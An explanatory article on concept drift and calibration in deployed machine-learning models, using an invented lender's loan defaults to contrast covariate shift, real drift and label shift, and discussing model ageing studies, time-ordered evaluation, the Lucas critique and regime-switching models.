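# Concept drift in deployed machine-learning systems and keeping agents calibrated as the economy changes

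## What concept drift and calibration mean

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives, and what the model learned may then be wrong. A model here is a rule that uses the known facts about a case to predict something not yet known. Engineers train it by having a computer search past cases with known outcomes for a rule that would have predicted those outcomes well. The model is deployed once someone starts using it on new cases. It then usually stays the same until its owners retrain it, while the customers, prices and laws around it keep changing. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes most machine-learning systems as reflecting the world as it was when someone built the model.

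A stale prediction does more damage when no one reviews it before it is used. An agent is a system that acts on its predictions, for example by lending, pricing or trading, with little human approval of each step. Its operators normally keep it within safety bounds, which are limits on what it may do, such as a cap on total lending or a confidence level below which a person must decide the case. They derive these limits from an estimate of risk. If that estimate comes from the agent's own model, an error in the model makes the limits wrong too.

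This problem recurs with economic data because a model trained in one regime may have to work in the next. A regime is a period in which economic relationships stay roughly stable, such as a run of years with low interest rates.

A hypothetical lender uses an agent that approves 1,000 personal loans a month. Of these, 700 go to borrowers in group A, of whom 2% default (stop repaying), and 300 go to borrowers in group B, of whom 8% default. That makes 14 defaults in group A and 24 in group B, for a total of 38, or 3.8% of all loans. By the time interest rates rise, the model has learned these default rates correctly and predicts 2% for anyone in group A and 8% for anyone in group B.

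### The two parts of a distribution

Statisticians write X for the facts known at the time of the decision and Y for the outcome. For the invented lender, X is the borrower's group and Y is whether the borrower defaults. The joint distribution, P(X,Y), is the share of all cases that falls into each combination of X and Y. Here, 1.4% of loans go to group A and default, 68.6% go to group A and get repaid, 2.4% go to group B and default, and 27.6% go to group B and get repaid. Webb and colleagues call this joint distribution the "concept", following *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013). Drift has occurred between two dates if the distribution differs between them.

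Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, sort the sources of drift by splitting the joint distribution into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, here 70% group A and 30% group B. P(Y given X) is the rate of each outcome among cases with the same inputs, here the default rate within a group. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution. For example, defaults in group B make up 30% × 8% = 2.4% of all cases. If the joint distribution has changed, at least one of the two factors must have changed.

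Covariate shift is a change in only the mix of cases. Suppose that after the rate rise more people from group B apply for credit, and the lender's loans are now split evenly between the two groups. Each group still defaults at its old rate, but the overall default rate rises to 5.0%, with 10 defaults in group A and 40 in group B. The model's predicted risk is still correct for every borrower, and its average prediction also rises to 5.0% because more borrowers now have a predicted risk of 8%.

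Real drift is a change in P(Y given X), so the correct prediction for the same input changes. Suppose instead that the mix stays at 70/30 but higher borrowing costs strain every household, and default rates rise to 3% in group A and 12% in group B. Now 21 borrowers in group A and 36 in group B default, an average of 5.7%. The inputs have not changed, so the model's average prediction is still 3.8%.

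| Invented lender, per 1,000 loans | Before the rate rise | Covariate shift | Real drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to groups A and B | 700 and 300 | 500 and 500 | 700 and 300 |
| Default rates in A and B | 2% and 8% | 2% and 8% | 3% and 12% |
| Defaults that happen | 38 | 50 | 57 |
| Defaults the model predicts | 38 | 50 | 38 |

A manager who watched only the monthly default rate would see trouble in both cases, at 5.0% or 5.7%, and would have little reason to suspect that the model was sound in one and wrong in the other. But the two cases need different remedies. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested several policies on artificial data streams. Retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% after a real change of rule, but by only 0.2 percentage points after a covariate shift, where it used 2,000 labelled examples (cases with known outcomes).

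The covariate shift was harmless to the lender's model only because the model already had the right rate for group B. A model trained on few such borrowers would have done worse. Webb and colleagues saw this effect in experiments with artificial streams, where the outcome depended on five attributes with three possible values each, or 243 combinations in all. After 100,000 examples, they changed how often each combination appeared but not its outcome. The errors of decision-tree learners jumped even though the correct tree had not changed, and larger shifts caused larger jumps. Webb and colleagues think the trees had never properly learned the rare combinations, some of which had now become common. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes shifts towards inputs that the old data covered thinly from shifts towards inputs that it did not cover at all.

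Both factors can also change together. Higher interest rates could plausibly change who applies and how well they repay in the same month. Lu and colleagues write that the two changes coincide in many real machine-learning applications. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues considered such combinations rarer than the simple types and impossible to solve at the time. If Lu and colleagues are right, the clean cases in the table are more useful for teaching than for describing what a lender will meet.

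### Label shift

The same joint distribution can also be written as P(Y) × P(X given Y), which is the overall rate of each outcome times the mix of inputs among cases with that outcome. In label shift, the overall rates change but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. For example, during an epidemic more patients have the disease, but the sick show the same symptoms as before.

Label shift is not a separate category from the other two. By Bayes' rule, which Gama and colleagues set out at the start of their survey, P(Y given X) equals P(Y) × P(X given Y) ÷ P(X). If the overall rate of an outcome changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, the rate among cases with the same inputs will generally change too.

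The invented lender shows how similar label shift and real drift can look. If its default rate rises from 3.8% to 5.7% by pure label shift, the 57 defaulters divide between the groups in the old proportion of 14 to 24. That puts 21 in group A and 36 in group B, the same numbers as under real drift. The 943 borrowers who repay also keep their old proportions, about 672 to 271. Group A then has 693 loans and a default rate of 3.0%, and group B has 307 loans and a default rate of 11.7%. Under real drift, the groups have 700 and 300 loans, with default rates of 3% and 12%. The only visible difference is that label shift leaves group A with seven fewer loans and group B with seven more, and chance alone would change the mix by more than that in an ordinary month.

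So a lender has to rely partly on assumption to say which kind of change it has met. Tasche (2023) points out that when an analyst has new inputs but no new outcomes, many different joint distributions fit those inputs perfectly. The analyst has to rule some out in advance, usually by assuming either label shift or covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would choose between the two by the direction of causation. They call the change covariate shift where the inputs cause the outcome, and prior probability shift, their name for label shift, where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues doubt that this distinction helps much, because the inputs in real tasks tend to include causes of the outcome, effects of it, and variables that are merely correlated with it. Lending looks like such a mixture, since a low income can cause a default, while a missed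 payment on another card is more often a symptom of the same trouble.

### What different authors call these things

Papers define these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Gama et al., Webb et al. and Lu et al. define concept drift broadly, as any change in P(X,Y). Moreno-Torres et al. call that "dataset shift". They propose "concept shift" as a better name for what others call concept drift, but use it only for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. They complained in 2012 that inconsistent names made the literature hard to search. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) still uses the narrow meaning. It simulates "concept drift" by changing which labels belong to the images without changing the images themselves, and calls a change in the images "covariate drift".

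"Virtual drift" usually means a change in P(X), often with the condition that P(Y given X) stays the same, though Gama and colleagues list several other meanings. Sources classify label shift differently. Webb and colleagues give "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in P(Y given X), which groups it with real drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) classifies a change in the overall rate of a class as virtual drift, provided the boundary between the classes remains valid. For an agent that uses the probabilities themselves and doesn't just sort cases into classes, it is safer to treat label shift as real drift, because in the label-shift version of the loan example the default rate rose in both groups.

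The wide sense of concept drift suits anyone who runs an agent, because a change in the mix of inputs can matter to the business even when the model is still correct. They can then use "real drift" for the narrow sense.

### Patterns in time and measures of size

Drift also differs in how it unfolds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns. In sudden drift, the distribution switches at once. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. In incremental drift, a single distribution keeps changing, with no distinct before and after. *CaDrift* (2026) adds recurrent drift, in which an old distribution comes back.

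A lender could face all four kinds of drift. Defaults might jump abruptly in the month that a government payment holiday ends. They might rise gradually as borrowers' fixed-rate mortgages expire one after another, with some households still under the old conditions and others under the new. Slowly rising rents and food prices would cause incremental drift, and a yearly peak in defaults after Christmas would be recurring drift. Webb and colleagues use a market crash as their example of abrupt change and a recession as their example of drawn-out change. They point out that drift on a regular cycle is fairly predictable, whereas the onset, length and size of a crash are hard to foresee.

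Gama and colleagues distinguish drift from outliers, which are one-off deviations that call for no adaptation. Webb and colleagues use the term "blips" for changes that fall between outliers and lasting change, such as an online shop's sales figures on Cyber Monday. A system that adapts to a blip and then fails to restore its old model will perform worse than one that ignored the blip.

The verbal categories blur at the edges. Webb and colleagues give the arrival of chips in credit cards as a case of incremental drift, because fraud patterns moved steadily as customers received new cards. Old and new cards were in use side by side, however, so by the definitions of Cerqueira and colleagues the same case looks gradual. Webb and colleagues therefore propose to measure drift. They begin with a distance D between the distributions at two times and build four quantities on it:

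- Magnitude is the distance between the distribution at the start of the drift and the distribution at its end.
- Duration is the time between start and end.
- Path length is the total distance travelled on the way, the sum of all the small steps. It is at least as large as the magnitude, and larger if the distribution wanders.
- Rate is the speed of change at a given moment. The average rate is path length divided by duration.

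They leave the choice of distance open. One simple distance is the share of cases that would have to change their combination of input and outcome to turn the old distribution into the new one. For the invented lender's real drift, 7 loans in group A and 12 in group B move from "repaid" to "default", so the magnitude is 19 loans in 1,000. If the change happens in a straight line over ten months, the average rate is 1.9 loans per 1,000 each month. If default rates overshoot to 4% and 16% before settling at 3% and 12%, the magnitude is the same but the path is three times as long.

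The covariate shift in the same example has a magnitude of 200 loans in 1,000, more than ten times that of the real drift, yet it left the model's predictions correct. Hellinger distance, which Webb and colleagues use in their experiments, also ranks the covariate shift as larger, at about 0.15 compared with 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of a drift in the joint distribution therefore doesn't show how much it harms predictions. This is a good reason to compute the measures separately for P(X) and P(Y given X), as Webb and colleagues also suggest. Under covariate shift, the measure for P(Y given X) is zero.

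Webb and colleagues acknowledge that terms like "abrupt" depend on thresholds somebody has to choose, and that on real data it will often be impossible to estimate the distributions at each moment well enough to compute their measures. Their formal categories also assume periods of complete stability with drift in between, an assumption they call questionable for many data streams. An economic regime is a looser concept, requiring only that relations stay stable enough for a model to be useful.

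### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, gives the example that when a calibrated model predicts a 10% risk of death, about 10% of such patients die.

The invented lender's model is calibrated before the rate rise and remains so under the covariate shift. Under the real drift it becomes miscalibrated: borrowers with a predicted risk of 2% default at a rate of 3%, and those with a predicted risk of 8% default at a rate of 12%. The crudest check, which *Perioperative risk scores* calls calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of the event. Here the average predicted risk is 3.8% and the overall default rate is 5.7%.

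The model still correctly ranks group B as riskier than group A. Statisticians call this ability to tell cases apart discrimination, and they usually measure it with the C-statistic, also known as the area under the curve or AUC. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that the calculation takes all possible pairs of one person who had the outcome and one who did not, and finds the share in which the model gave the higher probability to the person who had it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, the lender's model scores 0.67 before the rate rise and 0.68 after the real drift, even though both of its probabilities are then a third too low.

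After the covariate shift, the score falls to 0.66 even though both probabilities are correct, because the mix of borrowers has changed. *Model-Based ROC Curve* describes this effect, in which the mix of cases affects measured discrimination even when the model is valid. These changes in the score are too small for a lender to draw conclusions from. But a lender who monitored only the ranking score would have seen it fall when the model was fine, but not when the model was wrong.

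A model can rank people correctly and still be much worse calibrated than the one in the loan example. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* describes a hypothetical model that gives a high-risk patient 7% and a low-risk patient 1%, when the true risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the two patients correctly, but its probabilities are far too low to be useful. A model can also be calibrated but unable to rank. In the loan example, a model that assigned 3.8% to every applicant would have been calibrated before the rate rise, because 3.8% of them did default, but it could not have distinguished riskier borrowers from safer ones.

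Clinical studies that test an old model on later patients also show that a model can rank cases well while its probabilities are wrong. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* describes a model of death from a heart infection that was fitted to 155 patients treated between 2008 and 2017, then applied unchanged to 123 patients from 2018 onwards. In the later group it had a respectable AUC of 0.73, but its average predicted risk was 27.3%, against an observed 34.7%. That resembles the lender's real drift, though with so few patients the interval around the gap includes zero. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* provides firmer evidence of poor calibration, with errors in the opposite direction. On 152 later patients the model ranked well, with an AUC of 0.88, but its probabilities were on average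 too high and too extreme. The study found no significant change in the patients' characteristics or in how often the outcome occurred, so the cause may be overfitting to the original data rather than drift.

How much the distinction matters depends on what the agent does with its predictions. If the invented lender's agent only picked the safest 700 of 1,000 applicants, a correct ranking would be enough, and the real drift would not change whom it chose. An agent that sets interest rates needs the probabilities themselves, because it has to charge enough to cover expected losses. The people who write its safety bounds need them too. A monthly lending cap they had set to allow 38 defaults would now allow 57. In this simple case, multiplying both predictions by 1.5 would make them accurate again. This is the idea behind recalibration, which corrects a model's stated probabilities without retraining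 the model.

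## Why models trained on older data lose accuracy

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that turn the facts about a case into a prediction, and later events do not change them. The invented lender's model has two parameters, its default rates of 2% and 8%. Because these stayed fixed, its predictions did not reflect the real drift.

Frozen parameters would do no harm if the relation they describe were permanent. In economic data it often isn't, for several reasons.

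### Why learned relations expire

A model learns any correlation that helped predict past outcomes, whether or not it has a lasting cause. Suppose a bank's records show that workers at the town's one large factory rarely default, so its model rates them as safe. When the factory announces that it will close, the model still rates them as safe, although they are about to lose their income. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) treats a pattern as stable if its correlation with the target persists over all or most of the record, and as probably spurious if it appears only occasionally. That test wouldn't help the bank, because the factory was open throughout the period its records cover.

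Inputs can also move outside the range the model has seen. Suppose a house-price model was trained on data from years when mortgage rates stayed between 1% and 4%, and rates then reach 7%. A linear regression will extend its old slope to 7%, which may be wrong. A decision tree sorts cases by thresholds, and because it has no threshold above 4%, it treats a rate of 7% like a rate of 4%. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many such trees, normally have the same limitation.

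A variable missing from the inputs does no visible damage as long as its effect stays constant. Suppose Z is the level of interest rates, which the invented lender's model does not receive. Rates were low throughout the training period, so the model learned P(Y given X, Z = low) rather than P(Y given X) in general. More loans from the same years would only have made the 2% and 8% estimates more precise. Adding the interest rate as an input would not have helped either, because it barely varied. The choice of inputs also affects what kind of drift this is. The jump to 3% and 12% is real drift if the inputs leave out Z. If they include it, P(Y given X, Z) may never have changed, and the jump comes from a covariate shift into conditions for which the lender has no data.

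Finally, the way an input is measured can change. If a credit bureau revised its formula so that a borrower who used to score 640 now scored 670, a lender's model would treat the same person as safer. What a number means can also change even if its definition stays the same. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, give the example of "high income", which depends on what other people earn at the time. After years of inflation, a salary that was once near the top may be ordinary, but a model that learned a fixed threshold will still classify it as high.

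Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and a rising error rate doesn't show which ones are responsible. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did very well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting double the true incidence. Search habits may have changed, or the original correlations may have been partly accidental.

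### A systematic test of model ageing

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) present what they call the first analysis of AI "aging", where a model's age is the time since its last training. They tested four standard types of model: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. Their 32 datasets covered next-day weather in Basel, delays to patients' examinations at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 large US stocks.

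That gave 128 pairs of model type and dataset. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) on test data from that time. They then picked a random age dT and measured the error again on data from dT days later. The result was a ratio:

relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) ÷ MSE(t₀)

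A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues plotted the ratios against the model's age and traced the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

They report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs, which is about 116, and describe three main patterns:

- In gradual degradation, the error rises no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back for a while.
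- In explosive degradation, the model stays accurate for a long time and then fails abruptly. One neural network did this after about a year, while ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate.
- In the third pattern, the variability of the error grows. The median may stay low, but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widens, so the average looks acceptable while any single deployment becomes less predictable.

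Some other results from Vela and colleagues fit the mechanisms above. The errors of certain airport and hospital models rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, although the data showed no visible seasonality and the models usually predicted less than an hour ahead. They attribute this kind of pattern to hidden variables. They also retrained a model of patients' waiting times on successive three-month windows. Depending on the window, the average age of the waiting patients raised the prediction, lowered it or had no effect, as one would expect from correlations that hold only for a time.

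The 91% figure is easy to overinterpret. Vela and colleagues give no threshold for degradation, so a slight increase in error may count the same as a very large one. They propose a stricter standard, a relative error below 2, but chart it for only two datasets. The 128 pairs are also far from independent, since each of the 32 datasets appears four times and 26 of them cover airports or stocks. Every task was a regression, in which the model predicted a quantity such as a price or a delay. The study did not test probabilities, so it gives no rate at which a default model loses calibration.

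Two design choices probably bias the figure in opposite directions. Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, to test whether models fail even when nothing looks wrong. A lender's model would probably degrade more after a sharp rise in interest rates. But they also trained every model on a single year of data, and a short history can itself make a model fragile. When they cut the training data for one weather model from a year to three months, its errors became more strongly seasonal and peaked higher. The study is good evidence that ordinary models often get worse with age in calm conditions, but it doesn't show how quickly a particular lender's model would do so.

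### Whether drift explains the loss

Vela and colleagues also argue that data drift can trigger this degradation but does not fully explain it. They point out that some models stayed accurate even though the data visibly drifted, and that two models trained on the same data could age quite differently. They add that choosing training dates at random should have reduced the influence of any drift tied to the calendar. They conclude that the true causes lie in the models and should be corrected there.

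If "drift" means a visible change in the data, this is right. Under the broader definition, any change in P(X,Y), it is hard to sustain. Write f(x) for the model's prediction. Its expected squared error at a given time is

expected error = sum over all x and y of P(x,y) × (y − f(x))²

The model f is fixed after training, so if P(x,y) is the same at both dates, its expected error is too, and any difference in measured error is due to chance. If error rises systematically with the model's age, the joint distribution must have changed, even if a chart of the target looks flat. Choosing training dates at random does not remove this effect, because every simulated model was still tested on data from after its training year.

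A series that wanders slowly but always returns to the same long-run pattern is a borderline case of concept drift. A model trained on one year of such data learns a temporary state, and its error grows as that state fades. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether P(x,y) means the distribution in the current state or over the long run.

Vela and colleagues still have good reason to advise against using data drift alone to decide when a model needs retraining. The formula contains both P and f, so the same drift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. In the invented lender's case, a large covariate shift did not hurt predictions at all.

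### How random tests hide ageing

Developers commonly test a model by shuffling all their past cases, training on most of them and testing on the rest. Both sets then contain cases from every month, so the test covers only periods the model has already learned from. It effectively measures the model's accuracy when no time has passed since training.

Suppose the invented lender pools equal numbers of loans from before and after its real drift. In the pool, group A's default rate is 2.5% and group B's is 10%. A model trained on a random half of the pool will learn those rates and look accurate on the other half, where the predicted and observed default rates are both 4.75%. But next month's borrowers will default at 3% in group A and 12% in group B, or 5.7% overall. If the lender had instead trained on the earlier loans and tested on the later ones, it would have seen that the model predicted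 3.8% when the actual rate was 5.7%.

Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, say that, as a general rule, test data should resemble the new cases the model will meet. They warn that random splits can otherwise make a model look better than it is. The right test therefore depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a large comparison of models for tabular data (data in rows and columns), illustrates this with card fraud. Someone looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, but someone using the same data to block fraud as it happens needs a time-ordered split, in which every test case is later than every training case.

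Random splits can also leak information. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a popular dataset on demand for shared bicycles. If a developer shuffles it, the model can predict demand at one moment using training records from shortly before and after it, but a deployed model would not have the later records. Rubachev and colleagues also reviewed 100 datasets that researchers commonly use to compare tabular models. They judged that 53 of the sound ones might contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps that a time-ordered test requires.

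Rubachev and colleagues tested four models on time-ordered splits and on shuffled splits of the same size. The models generally performed worse on the time-ordered splits, and their ranking changed. XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, lost some of its lead over neural networks. The researchers suggest it may have been exploiting leaks in the shuffled data. A firm that chose its model by testing on shuffled data could therefore pick the wrong one and overestimate how well it will perform.

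Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that randomly splitting the data between training and validation improved performance on the TabReD datasets by about 2% on average. Validation data is the part that developers hold back to choose among versions of a model. The result is consistent with the findings above, because the final test cases still always came from the future. Rubachev and colleagues had reserved the newest data before the test period for validation, so their models never learned from it. The random split put some of it back into training.

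Cai and Ye then separated the effects on three models. Training on data right up to the test period improved results by 1.62%. Making the time gap between training and validation more like the gap between training and test added 0.59%. Their own time-ordered scheme, which trains on the newest data and validates on older data, matched the random division's average gain, and its results varied much less from run to run. We would expect these results if models lose accuracy as their training data gets older, because the most recent cases would then be the most useful for training.

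### Whether robust training methods help

Researchers have designed many training methods to withstand shifts in the data. Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including ordinary training, on five datasets: school yearbook photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers. Performance was an average of 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. They included only datasets with a substantial drop, so this figure is not typical.

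Some of the methods Yao and colleagues tested are designed to address temporary correlations. Invariant learning divides the past into windows and looks for relations that hold in all of them. Continual learning updates a model as new data arrives while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. They found that neither performed substantially better than ordinary training.

*TabReD* is closer to a lender's problem because its eight industrial datasets include loan defaults and Moscow house prices, and all its main tests are time-ordered. Rubachev and colleagues tried two robustness methods on a plain neural network. DeepCORAL trains the network to represent different periods in a similar way, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on the most recent fifth of the training data. On loan defaults, the plain network and reweighting both had an AUC of 0.8545, and DeepCORAL had 0.8549.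 On house prices, DeepCORAL did worse than the plain network and reweighting did slightly better. Overall, neither method improved on ordinary training across the eight datasets.

The methods that did well were mostly conventional: gradient-boosted trees, neural networks with a learned encoding of numerical inputs, and averages of several networks. Models that predict by looking up similar past cases had beaten these methods on older benchmarks, but not here. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that gradual drift makes old cases unreliable for predicting new ones.

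The error rate alone was also misleading in the loan data. The model's errors appeared to fall as the data moved further from the training period. Rubachev and colleagues explain that outcomes can become easier to predict over time, which hides the effect of training on older data. A model trained on data from the later period would have done even better.

Methods that take the date into account have done a little better. Cai and Ye gave three neural networks the date encoded as yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles, with an optional trend. The average gain was 0.54%, most of it in the simplest network, whereas supplying the date as an ordinary number made results slightly worse. Cai and Ye also propose shifting, stretching and reshaping each input according to its date, so that "high income" means the same thing in different years, and they report better results on benchmark data. But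 both methods rely on past patterns continuing, and a trend based on the date is always outside its training range once the model is in use.

Pretraining on many other datasets does not seem to prevent the loss either. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models predict text best when it comes from around the year of their training data. Their performance worsens steadily as the gap grows, and faster for later text than for earlier text. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones, and predict outcomes in a new table from its labelled examples without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three datasets, including one on repayment of home-equity credit, and report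 AUC losses of 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models pretrained on real tables scored higher overall but did not lose less. The shifts were in outcome rates, poverty level and region, so the study is only indirect evidence about how models age.

*Beyond IID* includes time-ordered tests among its 142 datasets. In the initial comparison, foundation models trailed well-tuned conventional models on these tests, but 57% of the time-ordered datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, a size at which these foundation models struggle anyway. After the analysis accounted for size and other features of the data, time order made no significant difference to how the best foundation model ranked. Several of the researchers declare that they help build models in the comparison. The ranking also compares models only with one another on later data, so it would not reveal a loss of accuracy that affected them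 all equally.

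## How economic change reaches a deployed agent

When an agent lends, sets prices or buys property, many of the changes that can make its model wrong are economic. Its operators usually cannot know when the next one will come, but before deployment they can work out which changes would matter, what kind of drift each would cause and how long they would take to notice it.

### Listing what an agent depends on

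Operators start by listing the range each economic condition covered during the training data's period, since the model may fail outside that range. They then ask whether a change in each condition would cause covariate shift, real drift or both.

The type of drift largely determines how soon a lender would see it. A new mix of borrowers shows up in applications within days or weeks. Real drift shows up only in outcomes, which arrive after the label delay, the time between a prediction and the outcome that shows whether it was right. Upstart (2026), a US company whose models approve and price personal loans, says that defaults come three to five months after a borrower first falls behind. After the real drift, the invented lender has 19 more defaults per 1,000 loans than its model predicts. If it waited four months for outcomes while lending at its usual pace, it would make 4,000 loans, with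 76 more defaults than predicted.

The table gives a possible list for this lender. The entries are reasoned guesses about how borrowers would behave, not measurements.

| Condition | What a change could do | Likely drift | When it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Higher rates put off some applicants and raise the payments on borrowers' other debts | Covariate shift, then real drift | Applications within weeks, defaults over months as fixed-rate deals end |
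| Inflation | The same salary buys less, and typical salaries rise | Real drift and covariate shift | Gradually, over many months |
| Employment | Some borrowers lose their income after approval | Real drift | Missed payments a month or two after layoffs, defaults later |
| Asset prices | Falling house prices stop owners from borrowing against their homes to repay | Real drift | House prices within weeks, defaults after months or longer |
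| Regulation | A payment holiday postpones defaults, or a new rule changes what credit records contain | Real drift, often sudden | On a date that is usually known in advance, though a holiday hides defaults until it ends |
| Competitors | A rival attracts the safest borrowers | Real drift and covariate shift | Fewer accepted offers within weeks, defaults after months |

Competitors can cause real drift even when no household becomes worse off. Suppose a rival with better data attracts 200 of the 700 borrowers in group A, all of whom would have repaid. The lender still has 14 defaults but only 500 loans in the group, so the default rate rises from 2% to 2.8%.

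Official statistics can give an early warning for several of the rows, but can also fail to show a change. Upstart reported that, by its own estimate, the economy was raising default risk 43% above normal in April 2026 and 49% above normal in May. The US unemployment rate stayed at 4.3% and the personal savings rate at 3.0%, so an operator monitoring only employment and savings would have missed the change.

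### The Lucas critique

Borrowers don't only react to what has already happened. They also act on what they expect, and a change in policy can change their expectations. The economist Robert Lucas drew attention to this problem in 1976. *Economic World Model* (2026) summarises his argument: equations that describe people's behaviour under one policy may not remain valid under another. Step by step, it goes like this:

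1. People base decisions partly on expectations. A household that expects interest rates to stay low will take on more debt than one that expects them to rise.
2. An analyst estimates a relation from data recorded under one policy. The estimate silently includes the expectations people held under that policy.
3. The policy changes in a systematic way. People notice, revise their expectations and behave differently.
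4. The estimated relation stops holding, however well it fitted the old data.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique as a problem for any learned model of an economy. In simplified form:

outcome = G(x, π(x))

Here x is the state of the economy, π is the rule that policymakers follow in that state, and G is the economy's response to both. A model trained under a single rule learns only the combined effect of G and π. If the rule changes, the model's predictions are wrong by the difference between the new combined effect and the old one.

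Suppose the invented lender's group A always has a default rate of 1% plus half the interest rate, and the central bank at first sets the interest rate equal to inflation. With inflation at 2%, the interest rate is 2% and the default rate is 2%. A model that receives only inflation will learn that the default rate is 1% plus half of inflation, and it will be right every time. Then the central bank starts setting the interest rate at twice inflation. Inflation is still 2%, but the interest rate is now 4% and group A defaults at 3%. The model still predicts 2%, so it is now wrong even though households respond to interest rates exactly as before.

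A lender that knew how households respond to interest rates, and had heard about the new rule, could have predicted the 3%. But that response may also depend on what households expect. A household that thinks the rise is temporary might draw on its savings to keep paying, while one that expects it to last might stop paying. This is why many economists after Lucas tried to build models from things they hoped policy would not change, such as people's preferences and technology.

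Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reviews the dispute. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique mattered only modestly for models of monetary policy. Lindé had argued in 2001 that a standard test for it cannot detect the problem in small samples, so a test that finds no problem may be weak evidence that none exists. Estrella and Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models with explicit expectations were less stable across changes of policy than simpler models based only on past data. Adding economic theory to a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain stable when policy changes.

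The same review cites a case where the critique did hold: the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment or spare capacity. McLeay and Tenreyro argue that the curve appeared to flatten because central banks changed their behaviour. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever a boom threatens to push up prices, inflation stays near its target at any level of unemployment, and the relation largely disappears from the data. A model trained on those data would learn that unemployment hardly affects inflation, and it could fail badly if the central bank stopped reacting.

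The size of a policy change also matters. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that people may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so relations estimated from past data can hold until then. For a lender, a quarter-point rise within the range of recent years is a weaker reason to distrust a model than a widely reported change in how the central bank sets rates. *Predictive economics* (2025) adds that the risk for machine-learning models is greatest when people adapt strategically. Besides responding to government policy, applicants can adapt to an agent's own decisions once they learn which answers get a loan approved.

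### Structural breaks and changes of regime

Economists use the term "structural break" for a lasting change in a relation that happens at a particular date. The invented lender's real drift would be a structural break if it happened in a single month and lasted.

Regime-switching models assume that the economy moves between a few regimes, each with its own parameters. The econometrician James Hamilton popularised them in 1989 with a model of US output that switches between expansion and recession. The analyst can't observe the regime directly, so they use the model to infer it from the data and to estimate the probability of moving from one regime to another.

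Suppose the invented lender's overall default rate is 3.8% in a calm regime and 5.7% in a strained one. A calm month has a 5% chance of being followed by a strained one, and a strained month has a 90% chance of being followed by another strained month. If we know this month is calm, the forecast default rate for next month is 95% × 3.8% + 5% × 5.7%, or about 3.9%.

If the strained regime then begins and 57 of 1,000 borrowers default, the forecast was 1.8 percentage points too low. But that result is more than 70 times as likely in the strained regime as in the calm one, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the strained regime rises from 5% to about 80%, and the next forecast rises to 5.2%. The model adapts after one bad month if outcomes arrive at once. If labels arrive several months late, it keeps giving the old forecast for that much longer.

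The method also requires past data from each regime. If the default rate jumped to 15%, this model would classify the economy as being in the strained regime and forecast far too few defaults.

No method can learn from past data about an unannounced break that has not happened yet. Suppose that next month's default rate will either stay at 3.8% or jump to 5.7%. The past data is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only that data must give the same forecast. If it forecasts one of these rates and the other occurs, it will be wrong by 1.9 percentage points. A forecast between the two will be wrong either way, but by less. A larger model or more data from the same past would not help.

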